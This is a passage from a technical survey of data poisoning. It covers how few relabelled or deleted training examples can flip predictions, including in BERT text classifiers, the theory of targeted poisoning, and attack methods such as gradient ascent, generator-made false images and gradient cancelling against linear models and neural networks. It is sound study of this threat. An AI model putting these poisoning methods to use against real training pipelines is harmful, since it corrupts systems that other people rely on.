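| Movie reviews | Word counts | 151 | 78%, 78% | 100%, 72% |
| Movie reviews | BERT | 303 | 79%, 72% | 100%, 73% |
| Essay grades | Word counts | 134 | 12%, 11% | 77%, 40% |
| Essay grades | BERT | 135 | 9%, 8% | 76%, 39% |
| Hate speech | Word counts | 415 | 67%, 60% | 99%, 87% |
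| Hate speech | BERT | 239 | 53%, 44% | 99%, 86% |
| Tweet sentiment | Word counts | 177 | 99%, 91% | 100%, 75% |
| Tweet sentiment | BERT | 569 | 90%, 68% | 100%, 68% |
| Joy or sadness | Word counts | 345 | 91%, 91% | not tested |
| Joy or sadness | BERT | 327 | 83%, 71% | not tested |
| Loan default | Customer data | not tested | not tested | 61%, 49% |

According to the relabelling paper's abstract, changing fewer than 2% of the labels can always flip a prediction. The body of the paper says "usually", which is closer to the evidence, since retraining confirmed a flip for only 39% to 87% of test points, depending on the task. The relabelled sets averaged 49 examples for hate speech (0.5% of the training data), 67 for loans (0.3%) and 139 for movie reviews (2%). In the same comparison, removing examples instead of relabelling them took five to eight times as many.

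Relabelling flipped fewer predictions than removal did on tweets and movie reviews with word counts, although a wrong label is the stronger change. This is likely because the search stops as soon as its estimate crosses the threshold and has no second round to correct the estimate. Essays were the hardest case for both searches. Only a tenth of the essays had the top grade, and for most test essays even the summed effect of all the helpful deletions did not reach the threshold. A failed search does not prove that a prediction is safe, because the sum may be wrong.

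Some predictions depended on a single training example. One film review praised a musical for rising above its plot of sex and drugs, and the classifier misclassified it as negative. Removing one negative review of a different film with sex and drugs in it from the training data would have reversed the prediction. Predictions close to the threshold tend to need fewer changes, but both papers also found confident predictions that a small set of changes could overturn.

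In another experiment, Yang, Xu and Yu randomly mislabeled a growing share of the training data. With up to 30% of the labels wrong, accuracy did not fall noticeably, but flipping a prediction took clearly fewer further label changes.

### Finding the exact number is hard

All these searches can overestimate how many changes are necessary. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* proves that computing the exact number of label changes needed is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers. This means a proposed answer is easy to check, but no known algorithm finds the answer quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

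The paper counts the fewest training labels an adversary must change so that some linear classifier fits all the training labels and gives the test point the label the adversary wants. This number equals the fewest errors a linear classifier can make on the original training labels while giving the test point that label, because the adversary can relabel exactly the examples that classifier gets wrong.

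The proof reduces the problem of finding a smallest vertex cover, which is NP-complete, to this one. A vertex cover of a network of points and links is a set of points that touches every link. Each point i becomes a training example with the single feature i and the label −1. Each link between i and j becomes an example with the features i and j, one extra feature shared by all links, and the label +1. The test point has only the extra feature, and the adversary wants it labelled −1. A linear classifier without a constant term must then give the extra feature a negative weight. If the examples for i and j both keep their labels, their weights must be negative too, so the classifier misclassifies the example for the link between them. At least one of these three labels must therefore change for every link, and relabelling the points of a smallest vertex cover takes the fewest changes. For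 a triangle, that takes two changes.

The published argument has a gap when the classifier also has a constant term. With a weight of 1 on every feature and a constant of −2, the classifier fits all the original labels and gives the test point the label −1, so no changes are necessary. Adding enough examples with no features and the label +1 closes the gap, because it keeps the constant from being negative.

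The exact number is too hard to compute for large datasets, so the paper calculates lower and upper limits on it. For the lower limit, it splits the training set into small parts, finds the exact number for each part, and adds these numbers up. The best classifier for the whole set makes at least as many errors on each part as that part's own best classifier, so the sum cannot exceed the exact number for the whole set. For the upper limit, the paper adds many copies of the test point with the wanted label, trains an ordinary classifier, and counts its errors on the original data.

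Across 15 datasets, the average upper limit ranged from about 1% of the training labels for handwritten digits to about 31% for loans. In 11 datasets, the average lower limit was below one label change. A linear classifier with 768 features can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred examples, so small parts often contribute nothing. The limits were more useful for some individual points. With census data, which had 80,136 training examples, the lower limit was above 500 label changes for 5% of the test points.

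The upper limits look much higher than the 2% from the influence-function search because this definition requires a perfect fit to the altered labels, and so also counts errors unrelated to the target. No linear classifier fits the tweets well, and the average upper limit there was 4,256 of 18,000 labels, compared with about 216 proposed by the influence-function search. Even when a suitable classifier exists, training may not find it. For the digits, the average upper limit was only 11 labels, but after those changes the retrained classifier gave the wanted answer just 17% of the time.

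### The theory of targeted corruption

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, asked how much of this fragility is unavoidable. Their adversary sees the training set and the test point, then replaces up to a fraction η of the training examples. The learner doesn't know which test point is the target. A test point counts as an error if any permitted replacement makes the learner wrong about it. When some rule in the class is perfect, the lowest error that any learner can guarantee is of order

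d · η,

where d is the VC dimension. The limits for overall error do not depend on d.

An example shows where the extra factor comes from. Suppose the rules in a class can label 21 inputs in every possible way. One input makes up a little over 80% of the population, and the other 20 make up just under 1% each. An adversary with a 1% budget can delete every copy of any one rare input. If the goal is to lower overall accuracy, the adversary must choose one, which causes an error of at most 1%. If the adversary knows the test point first, it can delete whichever rare input comes up. The learner then has to guess the label, so it is wrong on half of the rare inputs it is tested on, an overall error of about 10%. Hanneke and colleagues' adversary can achieve the same by replacing the deleted copies with more copies of the common input.

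Randomness does not help the learner much in this setting. The lower bound holds even if the learner makes random choices that the adversary cannot see, and a deterministic learner attains the same order of error. That learner may combine rules into one outside the original class. For linear classifiers with p features, Hanneke and colleagues also give a method that returns a linear classifier, but its guarantee is weaker, of order p³η.

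A learner needs randomness when no rule is perfect. Suppose the training set is 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, and the learner must predict the next one. Predicting whichever side came up more often gives the best possible error, 50%. The number of heads is within 100 of 5,000 about 95% of the time, so an adversary who knows the outcome of the next toss can nearly always make the wrong side the majority by changing about 1% of the tosses. This raises the error above 95%. Hanneke and colleagues prove that an adversary can force any non-random learner to make at least about twice the error of the best rule.

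Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, showed that a randomised learner escapes this. The best achievable error above that of the best rule is of order

√(d · η),

up to logarithmic factors. For a single coin, the learner can let its probability of predicting heads rise gradually as the share of heads passes through a window of width w around 50%. Changing a fraction η of the tosses then shifts that probability by about η/w. The price is that the learner sometimes picks the less likely side of a slightly biased coin, which costs up to about w. The total, w + η/w, is smallest when w = √η. With d different coins, the adversary can spend its whole budget on the target coin's share of the tosses, which multiplies η by d.

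With one coin and a budget of 1%, the formula gives 10%, ignoring constants. More data does not remove this error. The guarantee also holds if the adversary sees the learner's random choices before tampering, because the data source was fixed before the learner made those choices. These are worst cases over all possible data sources. For a large neural network, d · η is far above 1, so the theory gives no useful limit on the fragility that Ilyas and colleagues measured.

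### Which predictions are easy to flip

The success rate of an attack can vary widely between test points. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that make tiny changes to the pixels of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and leave their labels alone. They targeted 100 test images of planes, trying to get each image classified as each of the nine other classes in turn. The average success rate was 79%. The attack worked in all eight training runs in 59% of the cases, and less than 40% of the time in 17% of them.

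A test image's prediction is harder to flip if networks trained on clean data get it right early and consistently. Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks with different random seeds and calculated how often each test image received the correct label over all 40 passes through the data. For planes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 images most often labeled correctly and 94% of the time on the 50 least often labeled correctly. The finished network's confidence could not replace this measure. In one comparison, two groups of images both had an average confidence above 99.8%, but the attack succeeded on 47% of one group and 91% of the other.

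Consistency matters more when the budget is small. For dogs, the attack worked on nearly all images at a budget of 1%. At 0.1%, it succeeded on 26% of consistent images and 66% of inconsistent ones. But comparing these extremes overstates how well consistency predicts an attack's success. Among 200 random plane images, consistency had a correlation of only −0.14 with the success of the same attack, although the correlation was −0.51 for another attack. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each, the pattern disappeared, and the least consistent images were sometimes the hardest to flip. Xu and colleagues attribute this to networks that had not learned the data well enough. They did not test deletions, so it is unknown whether the same images also depend on few training examples.

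How often a prediction could be changed also depended on the target class. For bird images, the average success rate ranged from 60% for the hardest class to 84% for the easiest.

### Removal as a test of attribution methods

Researchers now use deletion to compare attribution methods, which trace a prediction back to the training examples behind it. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) followed the standard procedure. They took test examples that a model classified correctly, deleted the training examples that each method ranked as most important, retrained the model and counted how many of the predictions were now wrong. The better method flips more predictions with the same number of deletions. They deleted only examples from the test example's own class, so that a method could not score well just by preferring that class.

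Their own methods choose the training examples whose removal would leave a model most uncertain about the test point. Unlike a sum of separate scores, these methods account for overlap between near-duplicates. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, they flipped clearly more predictions than the alternatives at every budget. On CIFAR-10, an older method called TRAK did almost as well. On a language task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, influence functions did best when the number of deletions was small. No method led on all three datasets, so a good way to estimate how few deletions flip a given prediction is to run several searches and keep the smallest set that retraining confirms.

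## Added and altered points against linear classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and predicts one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. The two standard kinds are logistic regression, which minimises the logistic loss, and the linear support vector machine (SVM), which minimises the hinge loss. Both usually add a penalty on large weights. Neither minimises the number of training errors, so the limit of about 2η on the harm from altered points does not apply to them, and a few false points can do far more harm.

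### One distant point

Suppose there is one feature x and the score is w·x, with no constant, so that only the sign of w affects the predictions. Fifty training points lie at x = 1 with the label +1, and fifty lie at x = −1 with the label −1. Any w of 1 or more labels all of them correctly with no hinge loss. The adversary then adds a single point at x = 1000 with the label −1. The total loss becomes

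100 · max(0, 1 − w) + max(0, 1 + 1000w).

At w = 1, the false point alone costs 1,001. At w = −0.001 it costs nothing, while the 100 clean points cost 1.001 each, or 100.1 in total. This is the minimum, so the learner chooses a negative weight and gets every clean point wrong. A learner that counted errors would have kept a positive weight, which makes one error instead of 100. (If the classifier also has a constant, it ends up giving every point the label −1, and accuracy falls to 50% instead of zero.)

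For both hinge and logistic loss, w in this example has the same sign as the sum Σ yᵢxᵢ. Each clean point adds 1 to the sum, and the false point subtracts 1,000. The hinge loss rises by at most 1 per unit change in the score, but the score is the weight times the feature, so a large feature multiplies a point's effect on the weight.

Limiting the range of the features removes most of this power. If every feature has to lie between −R and R, k false points can subtract at most kR from the sum, so reversing the classifier takes more than 100/R of them. With R = 10 the adversary needs 11 false points, and with R = 1 it needs 101, which is more than the number of clean points. Pixel brightness has a natural limit, but word counts and reported incomes have none unless the learner imposes one.

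### The attack as a two-level problem

With many features, the adversary can't read the best attack off a simple sum. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, define the best insertion attack as the solution to an optimisation problem with another one inside it. Let D be the clean training set, P the set of false points and C the permitted region, which contains every point the adversary may use. The adversary's problem is to

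maximise the test error of h_P over all P with P ⊆ C and |P| ≤ ηn,

where h_P is the classifier that minimises Σ ℓ(h; x, y) over the points in D ∪ P.

The inner problem is the learner's ordinary training. The outer problem is hard because the adversary has to solve the inner one to evaluate each P, and because the test error changes in jumps. Attacks usually maximise the average loss on a validation set instead of the test error, but this loss can also have many local maxima.

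The simplest attack changes only the labels of existing points. The adversary has as many sets of k labels to search as sets of k deletions, so practical attacks use shortcuts here as well.

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) proposed a second approach, which adjusts a false point's features by gradient ascent. The adversary copies a training point, gives the copy the wrong label and moves it a small step in the direction that most increases the hinge loss on a validation set. The adversary updates the SVM after each step and continues until the loss stops rising.

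To find the direction, the adversary must know how the fitted SVM would respond to a small move. Training points fall into three groups: those exactly on the SVM's margin, those on the wrong side of it and those safely beyond it. As long as no point changes group, the fitted SVM satisfies a set of linear equations, and differentiating them gives the response. The method finds only a local maximum, and it can stall if the false point ends up safely beyond the margin, where it has no effect on the fit. For a linear SVM, moving the point outward keeps increasing the harm, so the search has no natural stopping place. In a test on artificial data with both features limited to the range −4 to 4, the point ended up in a corner of the permitted square.

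In other attacks, the adversary first picks a bad classifier as a target, typically by training on data with flipped labels, and then looks for false points that lead the learner to it. A classifier is the learner's optimum if the loss gradients of all training points and the gradient of any weight penalty add up to zero. At the target, the false points' gradients therefore have to cancel those of the clean data and the penalty. Whether a few points can do this depends on how large their gradients can be, which in turn depends on the permitted region. Suya and colleagues tried targets with error rates from 5% to 70% and kept whichever gave the strongest attack.

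They also derived a way to check whether an attack is optimal. If the permitted region includes everywhere that clean data can lie, a larger budget never makes the best attack weaker, because the adversary can use any surplus to add points drawn from the same mixture of clean and false data that the learner already has, which doesn't change the learner's optimum. On Enron, a collection of spam and legitimate emails, several established attacks did less harm when they added more points, so those attacks are not optimal.

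### Random and chosen label errors

Suppose that 90 of the 100 points in the one-feature example are at a distance of 1 from zero and the other ten are at a distance of 20, all with correct labels. The sum Σ yᵢxᵢ is then 290. Flipping the label of a distant point lowers the sum by 40, so eight such flips bring it to −30 and reverse the classifier. Eight random flips do this only if they all hit distant points, and the chance of that is about one in four billion. Otherwise, accuracy stays at 100%. If all 100 points were at a distance of 1, the adversary would need 51 flips and would gain nothing by choosing which points to flip.

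*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* reports a similar gap for a single false point. Each SVM learned from 100 MNIST images to distinguish two handwritten digits. With one randomly chosen image added under the wrong label, the test error was 2% to 5%. After gradient ascent altered that image's pixels, the error was 15% to 20% in the runs the paper shows. The false point was 1% of the training set in both cases, but in the second the adversary chose its features as well as its label. The training sets were very small for images with 784 pixels, and the results varied a lot from run to run.

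Random label errors can still noticeably lower accuracy when there are many of them. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained linear classifiers on 8,000 images from ten classes, after giving random wrong labels to a randomly chosen share of the images. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on 2,000 clean test images.

| Wrong labels | MNIST, logistic regression | MNIST, SVM | Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | Fashion-MNIST, SVM |
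|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 84.0% | 83.0% | 76.7% |
| 5% | 87.7% | 81.3% | 81.1% | 71.5% |
| 10% | 85.9% | 80.5% | 79.8% | 70.1% |
| 20% | 83.0% | 79.1% | 78.0% | 70.7% |

Accuracy fell by less than the share of wrong labels in every case except the SVM on Fashion-MNIST at 5%. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, never lost a full percentage point. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance. Khan and Abusaqer did not test deliberately chosen label flips. The harm from random errors also varies with the data, since they hardly affected the text classifiers that Yang, Xu and Yu studied.

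### Why some datasets resist attack

The harm from carefully chosen points varies even more. Suya and colleagues ran four leading attacks against undefended linear classifiers, adding false points equal to 3% of each training set. With enough data, a learner that minimised its training errors would lose at most about three percentage points. The table shows the strongest attack's effect on each dataset. Adult contains census records, used to predict whether a person's income is high or low. Dogfish contains photographs of dogs and fish.

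| Dataset | SVM error before the attack | Increase, SVM (points) | Increase, logistic regression (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ region size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 1.8 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 2.3 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 2.5 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 5.8 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 6.8 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
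| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 33.0 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The four attacks usually did about equally well on a given dataset, but the harm varied more than tenfold between datasets. The error before the attack does not explain this variation. Adult was by far the hardest dataset to classify, yet the attacks added little to its error. When Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of Enron emails closest to the boundary, the SVM made almost no errors on clean data but was as vulnerable as before.

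The last two columns use three quantities measured along the direction of the clean classifier's weights. Separation is the distance between the two classes' average scores, and spread is the standard deviation of scores within a class. Region size is the difference between the highest and lowest scores that a permitted point can have.

Suya and colleagues derived the role of these quantities from a model with one feature, in which the two classes are equally common and follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ. False points may lie anywhere from −u to u. To keep the analysis tractable, they fixed the weight at either 1 or −1, so the learner chooses only a threshold and which side of it is positive. The best attack then needs at most two kinds of false point, those labelled positive at −u and those labelled negative at u.

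In a wide enough region, these points reverse the classifier. Take class centres at −5 and 5, σ = 1 and a budget of 3%. A classifier that points the right way has almost no hinge loss on clean data, while one that points the wrong way has an average loss of 6. A false point at the edge costs 1 + u in the right direction and nothing in the wrong one, so reversal requires

0.03 · (1 + u) ≥ 6,

or u of at least about 199. Almost every prediction is then wrong.

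In a narrower region, the adversary can only shift the threshold. The false points push it with a constant force, because the hinge loss has the same slope however large it is. As the threshold moves towards one class, more clean points of that class start to push back, and it stops where the forces balance. With u = 20 and the same centres and budget, their formula gives these errors:

| σ | Error before the attack | Error after the best attack |
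|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.9% | 16.0% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 1 | almost 0 | 0.3% |

Better separation relative to the spread therefore means a lower error after the attack, but not always a smaller increase in error. The increase is largest in the middle row. When the error before the attack is close to zero, as on most of the benchmark datasets, the increase and the error after the attack are nearly equal.

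Fixing the weight also understates how much the region matters. A real SVM can shrink its weight to reduce the loss on extreme false points, which brings the scores of all the clean points closer to the boundary. A small shift of the boundary then causes many errors. In simulations with a free weight, the harm grew steadily with u instead of appearing all at once.

For real data with many features, Suya and colleagues prove only an upper limit:

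error after the attack ≤ clean loss + η · (largest loss on a permitted false point).

The clean loss is the average surrogate loss of the clean classifier on clean data. The limit holds because the poisoned classifier minimises the total loss, so its total cannot exceed the clean classifier's on the same data. Every misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error cannot exceed that total either. Separation and spread affect the first term, and region size affects the second.

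The limit is far above the error that attacks cause. For the digits 1 and 7, the lowest limit found by searching over classifiers was about 20%, while the strongest attack produced an error of 3.6%. For Dogfish, the figures were 35% and 8.7%. Some of the gap may come from attacks that are weaker than the best possible, and some from using hinge loss to bound the error count.

Suya and colleagues isolated the effect of region size by letting the false images of 1s and 7s have pixel values from 0 to c, although real pixels stop at 1. With the clean data unchanged, the false images increased error by 2.4 points at c = 1, 7.8 at c = 5 and 15.6 at c = 10. They also replaced clean images far from the boundary with copies of images near it, which raised the increase to 8.1 points. That change reduced separation relative to both the spread and the region size, so it does not show how much each ratio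 matters.

The Adult dataset weakens the evidence for the two ratios. Its ratio of separation to spread is 9.65 without the test points that the clean classifier gets wrong, but 1.45 with all test points included. The lower value is close to Enron's 1.15, although the attacks barely reduce accuracy on Adult. Suya and colleagues reasonably argue that points already misclassified give little information about new errors. But for Adult, the one dataset with a high initial error, the ratio's fit depends on excluding those points.

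On Dogfish, the adversary had access to the test images and added false points that exploited peculiarities of that small set. In one comparison with a 3% budget, the poisoned classifier's error was 31.8% on the clean test images but only 6.5% on the clean training images. Suya and colleagues therefore used both sets to estimate the harm on new data.

A learner can sometimes separate the classes better by choosing better features. In another experiment, Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships in CIFAR-10, using features from neural networks trained on clean images. Deeper networks and longer training gave features that separated the classes better, and attacks on the linear classifiers did less harm. The same pattern appeared when the networks' training images included no trucks or ships, though the correlation between the harm and the ratio of separation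 to spread weakened from −0.98 to −0.66.

### When hinge loss resists corrupted points

Talwar (2020), in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, proved that under some conditions an ordinary hinge-loss learner can lose almost no accuracy even if a constant share of its labels is wrong. The theorem treats each example as an arrow (a vector) of length at most 1, and limits the length of the learner's weight vector to 1/γ. It uses three quantities:

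- The margin γ is the smallest distance between a clean point and the true boundary.
- The density ρ describes how much company clean points have. Talwar imagines a thin slab, or "pancake", around a clean point, at right angles to the learned weight vector and extending at most γ/2 to each side. Each point of the negative class counts at its mirror image. The slab has to contain at least a share ρ of the clean training points.
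- The combined pull S is the greatest length one can get by multiplying the corrupted points' vectors by their labels and adding up any selection of them.

If all but a share β of clean points have pancakes this dense in every direction, and

(1 − η) · ρ · γ · n > 2S,

the learned classifier gets at most a share β of new clean points wrong.

The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the learned classifier misclassifies a clean point with a dense pancake. The other clean points in the pancake have nearly the same score, which is too low for the hinge loss to reach zero, so each of them still pulls on the weights. They all lie at least γ from the true boundary on their correct sides, so together they pull towards the true direction with a force of at least (1 − η)ργn. The clean points outside the pancake pull the same way or not at all. Only the corrupted points can pull against them, with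 a force of at most S. If S is less than (1 − η)ργn, turning the weights towards the true direction would lower the total loss, so the learner can't have minimised it. The factor of 2 allows for the case where the limit on the weights prevents a direct turn.

The amount of corruption the learner tolerates therefore depends on how closely the corrupted points' vectors can align. If the adversary chooses the points' features, it can make all k vectors point in the same direction, which gives S = k. The learner then tolerates a corrupted fraction η of order γρ.

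An adversary who can only flip labels has to use the vectors already in the data. In many dimensions, these mostly point in different directions, so their pulls largely cancel. For well-spread data with d features, Talwar shows that S is at most of order

√k + k · log(2n/k) / √d,

plus a term for the distance of the class centres from zero. With d = 10,000, n = 100,000 and k = 10,000, this expression is about 400, compared with 10,000 for vectors that all line up. If the margin is a large enough constant times 1/√d, the learner tolerates a constant fraction of flipped labels, though the theorem does not say how large that fraction is.

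Choosing the labels gives the adversary little advantage here, because Talwar's conditions for random and chosen flips differ only by a logarithmic factor. The one-feature example with ten distant points behaved differently because its vectors had very unequal lengths and could all pull along the same line.

The share of errors β can be far smaller than η without contradicting the lower limits for overall error. Those limits come from distributions with a heavy point (one very common input). The pancake around such a point can contain only copies of that point, too few to outweigh the adversary's false copies. Talwar's density condition rules this out.

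Without such conditions, a little corruption can make hinge loss fail. Talwar cites a result by Philip Long and Rocco Servedio that, in the worst case, no convex surrogate loss can keep the error below ε if η exceeds the order of εγ. For an error of 1% and a margin of 0.1, that is about 0.1% of the data, ignoring constants. *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise* (2015) shows that hinge loss can also fail without distant points. On some distributions, even if every label has only a small probability of being wrong, the hinge-loss learner stays worse than the best classifier by a fixed amount, however much data it has.

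Real data may not have the margin that Talwar assumes. Khan and Abusaqer's linear classifiers got 10% to 23% of test images wrong even when trained on clean data, which suggests that many images fall close to any linear boundary or on the wrong side of it. The theorem can cover such images only by counting them as corrupted, which uses up part of the corruption it can tolerate before an adversary changes anything.

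## Added and altered points against neural networks

Attacks that ruin some linear classifiers do much less harm to neural networks. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) tested one of them, the back-gradient attack, on a small network that classifies MNIST digits. They added false images equal to 3% of the training set, which took 2,153 hours of computation, and accuracy fell by 0.09 percentage points. Networks may resist false data, but the small loss is at least partly due to a weak attack, because later attacks did far more damage with the same proportion of false images.

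### Why the search is harder

The adversary has the same two-level problem as against a linear classifier, but no simple equations describe how a trained network changes when a false point moves. Testing one set of false points takes a full training run. The adversary also has far more to choose. In a CIFAR-10 training set of 35,000 images, a 3% budget allows 1,050 false images with 3,072 numbers each, or over three million numbers in total.

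A network's training loss also has many low points, and the one that training reaches depends on the random seed. The influence function estimates how one low point shifts when the data change slightly, but a false image may cause training to reach a different one.

One shortcut is to maximise the training loss instead of the loss on clean validation data. The adversary can then raise the training loss by adding images that are hard to fit, whether or not they change how the network classifies other images. When Lu and colleagues tried such an attack on MNIST, the network's accuracy rose from 99.13% to 99.55%.

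### Training a second network to make false images

Lu and colleagues' own attack uses a second network, a generator, that takes training images with their labels and returns altered images. They first train the generator to reproduce its input, so that the altered images start out looking like real ones. The attack then repeats these steps:

1. The generator alters a sample of training images, which keep their correct labels.
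2. A copy of the victim network takes 20 ordinary training steps on the clean and altered images together.
3. The adversary calculates how a small change to the generator would affect the copy's validation loss, and changes the generator to raise it.

With φ for the generator's parameters and θ for the copy's weights, the slope in the third step is

dL_val/dφ = −∇²_φθ L_train · (∇²_θθ L_train)⁻¹ · ∇_θ L_val.

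The first factor describes how the generator affects the copy's training. The middle one is the inverse Hessian, as in the influence function, and the last is the direction in which a change of weights does most harm on validation data. An iterative method avoids storing the Hessian. The adversary adjusts the generator rather than each image, so the running time doesn't grow with the number of false images.

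Finally, the adversary adds the altered images to the clean ones and trains a new network from scratch. The table shows the loss of accuracy at a budget of 3% and, for comparison, the loss from adding ordinary images with wrong labels. ResNet-18 is a widely used image network with 18 layers.

| Dataset and classifier | Clean accuracy | Loss from wrong labels (points) | Loss from generated images (points) |
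|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 5.54 |

On MNIST, all three accuracy losses are smaller than the 3 percentage points that an adversary could force on a learner that minimises training errors. On CIFAR-10, all three are larger, and ResNet-18's error rate roughly doubled, from 5% to 10.6%. The attack on ResNet-18 took 162 hours on eight graphics processors.

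The adversary in these experiments knows the victim's architecture and training procedure. False images made for logistic regression lowered the accuracy of the two MNIST networks by only 0.12 and 0.27 percentage points. Images made for the convolutional network had a larger effect on other models, lowering accuracy by 3.22 points for logistic regression and 1.47 for the fully connected network.

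### Aiming for a chosen set of weights

Some networks with weights close to the clean network's are much less accurate. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, used an existing method that overwrites a network's weights directly, without any training data. A change half as large as the weights lowered the MNIST convolutional network's accuracy by about 25 points. The 2022 attack moved the weights further but lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. Lu and colleagues therefore asked whether training on any false data could produce the bad weights.

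Their attack, gradient cancelling, takes such a set of weights as its target. As with linear classifiers, training can settle at the target only if the gradients there add up to zero:

g_clean + η · g_false = 0,

where g_clean and g_false are the average gradients of the clean and false points, and η is the number of false points divided by the number of clean ones. The adversary starts from random training images and adjusts their pixels to make the left-hand side as small as possible. The labels stay the same. The weights are fixed at the target throughout, so the search needs no training runs. The adversary trains a network only afterwards, to check the result.

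For some targets, no false points can satisfy the equation unless η exceeds a threshold. In logistic regression with two classes, let t be a point's label (+1 or −1) times its score under the target weights, so that t is positive if the target classifies the point correctly. If all the weights grow in proportion, the point's loss changes at the rate

−t / (1 + eᵗ).

A bad target gets most clean points wrong, so their losses would fall if the weights shrank. To hold the weights in place, the false points must favour larger weights. Only points that the target classifies correctly do so, and each contributes at most about 0.278, at t ≈ 1.28. With a smaller t there is little score to enlarge, and with a larger t the target already fits the point well. If s is the average rate for the clean points, the adversary therefore needs

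η ≥ s / 0.278,

however extreme the false points are.

If the target in the earlier example (100 clean points at x = 1 and x = −1, labelled by their sign) is a weight of −1, then s is 0.73 and the threshold is 2.6, so the adversary would have to add at least 263 false points. A weight of −0.01 also misclassifies every clean point, but its threshold is only 0.018, and two false points at x = 82.4 labelled −1 are enough to produce it. The threshold can therefore rule out a particular weight without ruling out the same loss of accuracy from another weight.

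Least squares has no such threshold. Its residuals are unbounded, so an adversary who can choose the false values freely can produce any coefficients with any positive fraction of false points.

For a neural network, the same argument applies to the last layer, but it gives only a necessary condition because the false points must also cancel the gradients in all the other layers. With ten classes, the proven threshold is about a quarter of what the two-class formula gives, but Lu and colleagues report the two-class figure, which they found to be a better guide to their results. The table shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for false images equal to 3%, 10% and 100% of the clean training set. ResNet-34 is a deeper version of ResNet-18.

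| Dataset and classifier | Loss at the target weights | Two-class threshold | Loss at 3% | Loss at 10% | Loss at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 70.9 | 115% | 23 | 63.8 | 67.0 |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 20.0 | 248% | 6.1 | 9.8 | 12.1 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 24.8 | 98% | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.7 | 129% | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 |
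| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 24.8 | 108% | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 |

When the budget equalled the two-class threshold, the accuracy losses were within two percentage points of those at the target weights. But the adversary can do harm without reaching the target. With a budget of 3%, far below the threshold, ResNet-18 lost more than half as much accuracy as it did at the target weights. The threshold mattered much more in a small artificial problem with two features and two classes, where accuracy fell from 100% to 0% only once the budget reached the threshold.

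### Keeping the false images valid

The losses in the last table come from false images whose pixel values may lie outside the range of real ones. When Lu and colleagues clipped the values to the range of the clean MNIST images, the loss at 3% fell from about 23 to 11.3 points for logistic regression and from 9.6 to 5.9 for the convolutional network. The size of the permitted region therefore matters for networks, as it did for linear classifiers.

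*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) repeated the gradient cancelling attack on CIFAR-10 but allowed only valid colour images, and the attack lowered accuracy by less than one point. Under the same restriction, the paper's own attack altered 1,000 of the 40,000 training images, including their labels, and lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 78%. For comparison, a single-layer network trained on the clean images reaches 83%.

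This attack returns to the two-level problem without a fixed target. The adversary adjusts the false images directly using a metagradient, which measures how a small change to the training data would affect the finished model. The method works well only if the outcome of training responds smoothly to such changes, so the paper uses a modified training procedure. If the victim used an unmodified procedure, the adversary would have to make the images on a modified copy and hope that they also harmed the victim's model.

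The loss of 14.4 points is almost six times the budget of 2.5%, and far above the limit of 2η, or 5 points, for a learner that minimises training errors. Under the same rules and with the same network, one search found images that lowered accuracy by less than a point and another found images that lowered it by 14, so the failure of one attack is weak evidence that a network is robust. A better search might find more damaging images, so these figures are lower limits on the possible loss.

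### Small changes to every image

An adversary who can alter the whole training set can push accuracy below chance with changes that people barely notice. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images, then adjusted each training image to raise that network's loss. They changed no pixel by more than 8 on the 0–255 brightness scale and kept the correct labels. A new ResNet-18 trained on the altered images classified 6.25% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.56% after ordinary training and 10% for random guessing. Four other architectures, which were not used to make the images, scored between 6% and 11%. Random noise of the same size lowered ResNet-18's accuracy only to 90.5%.

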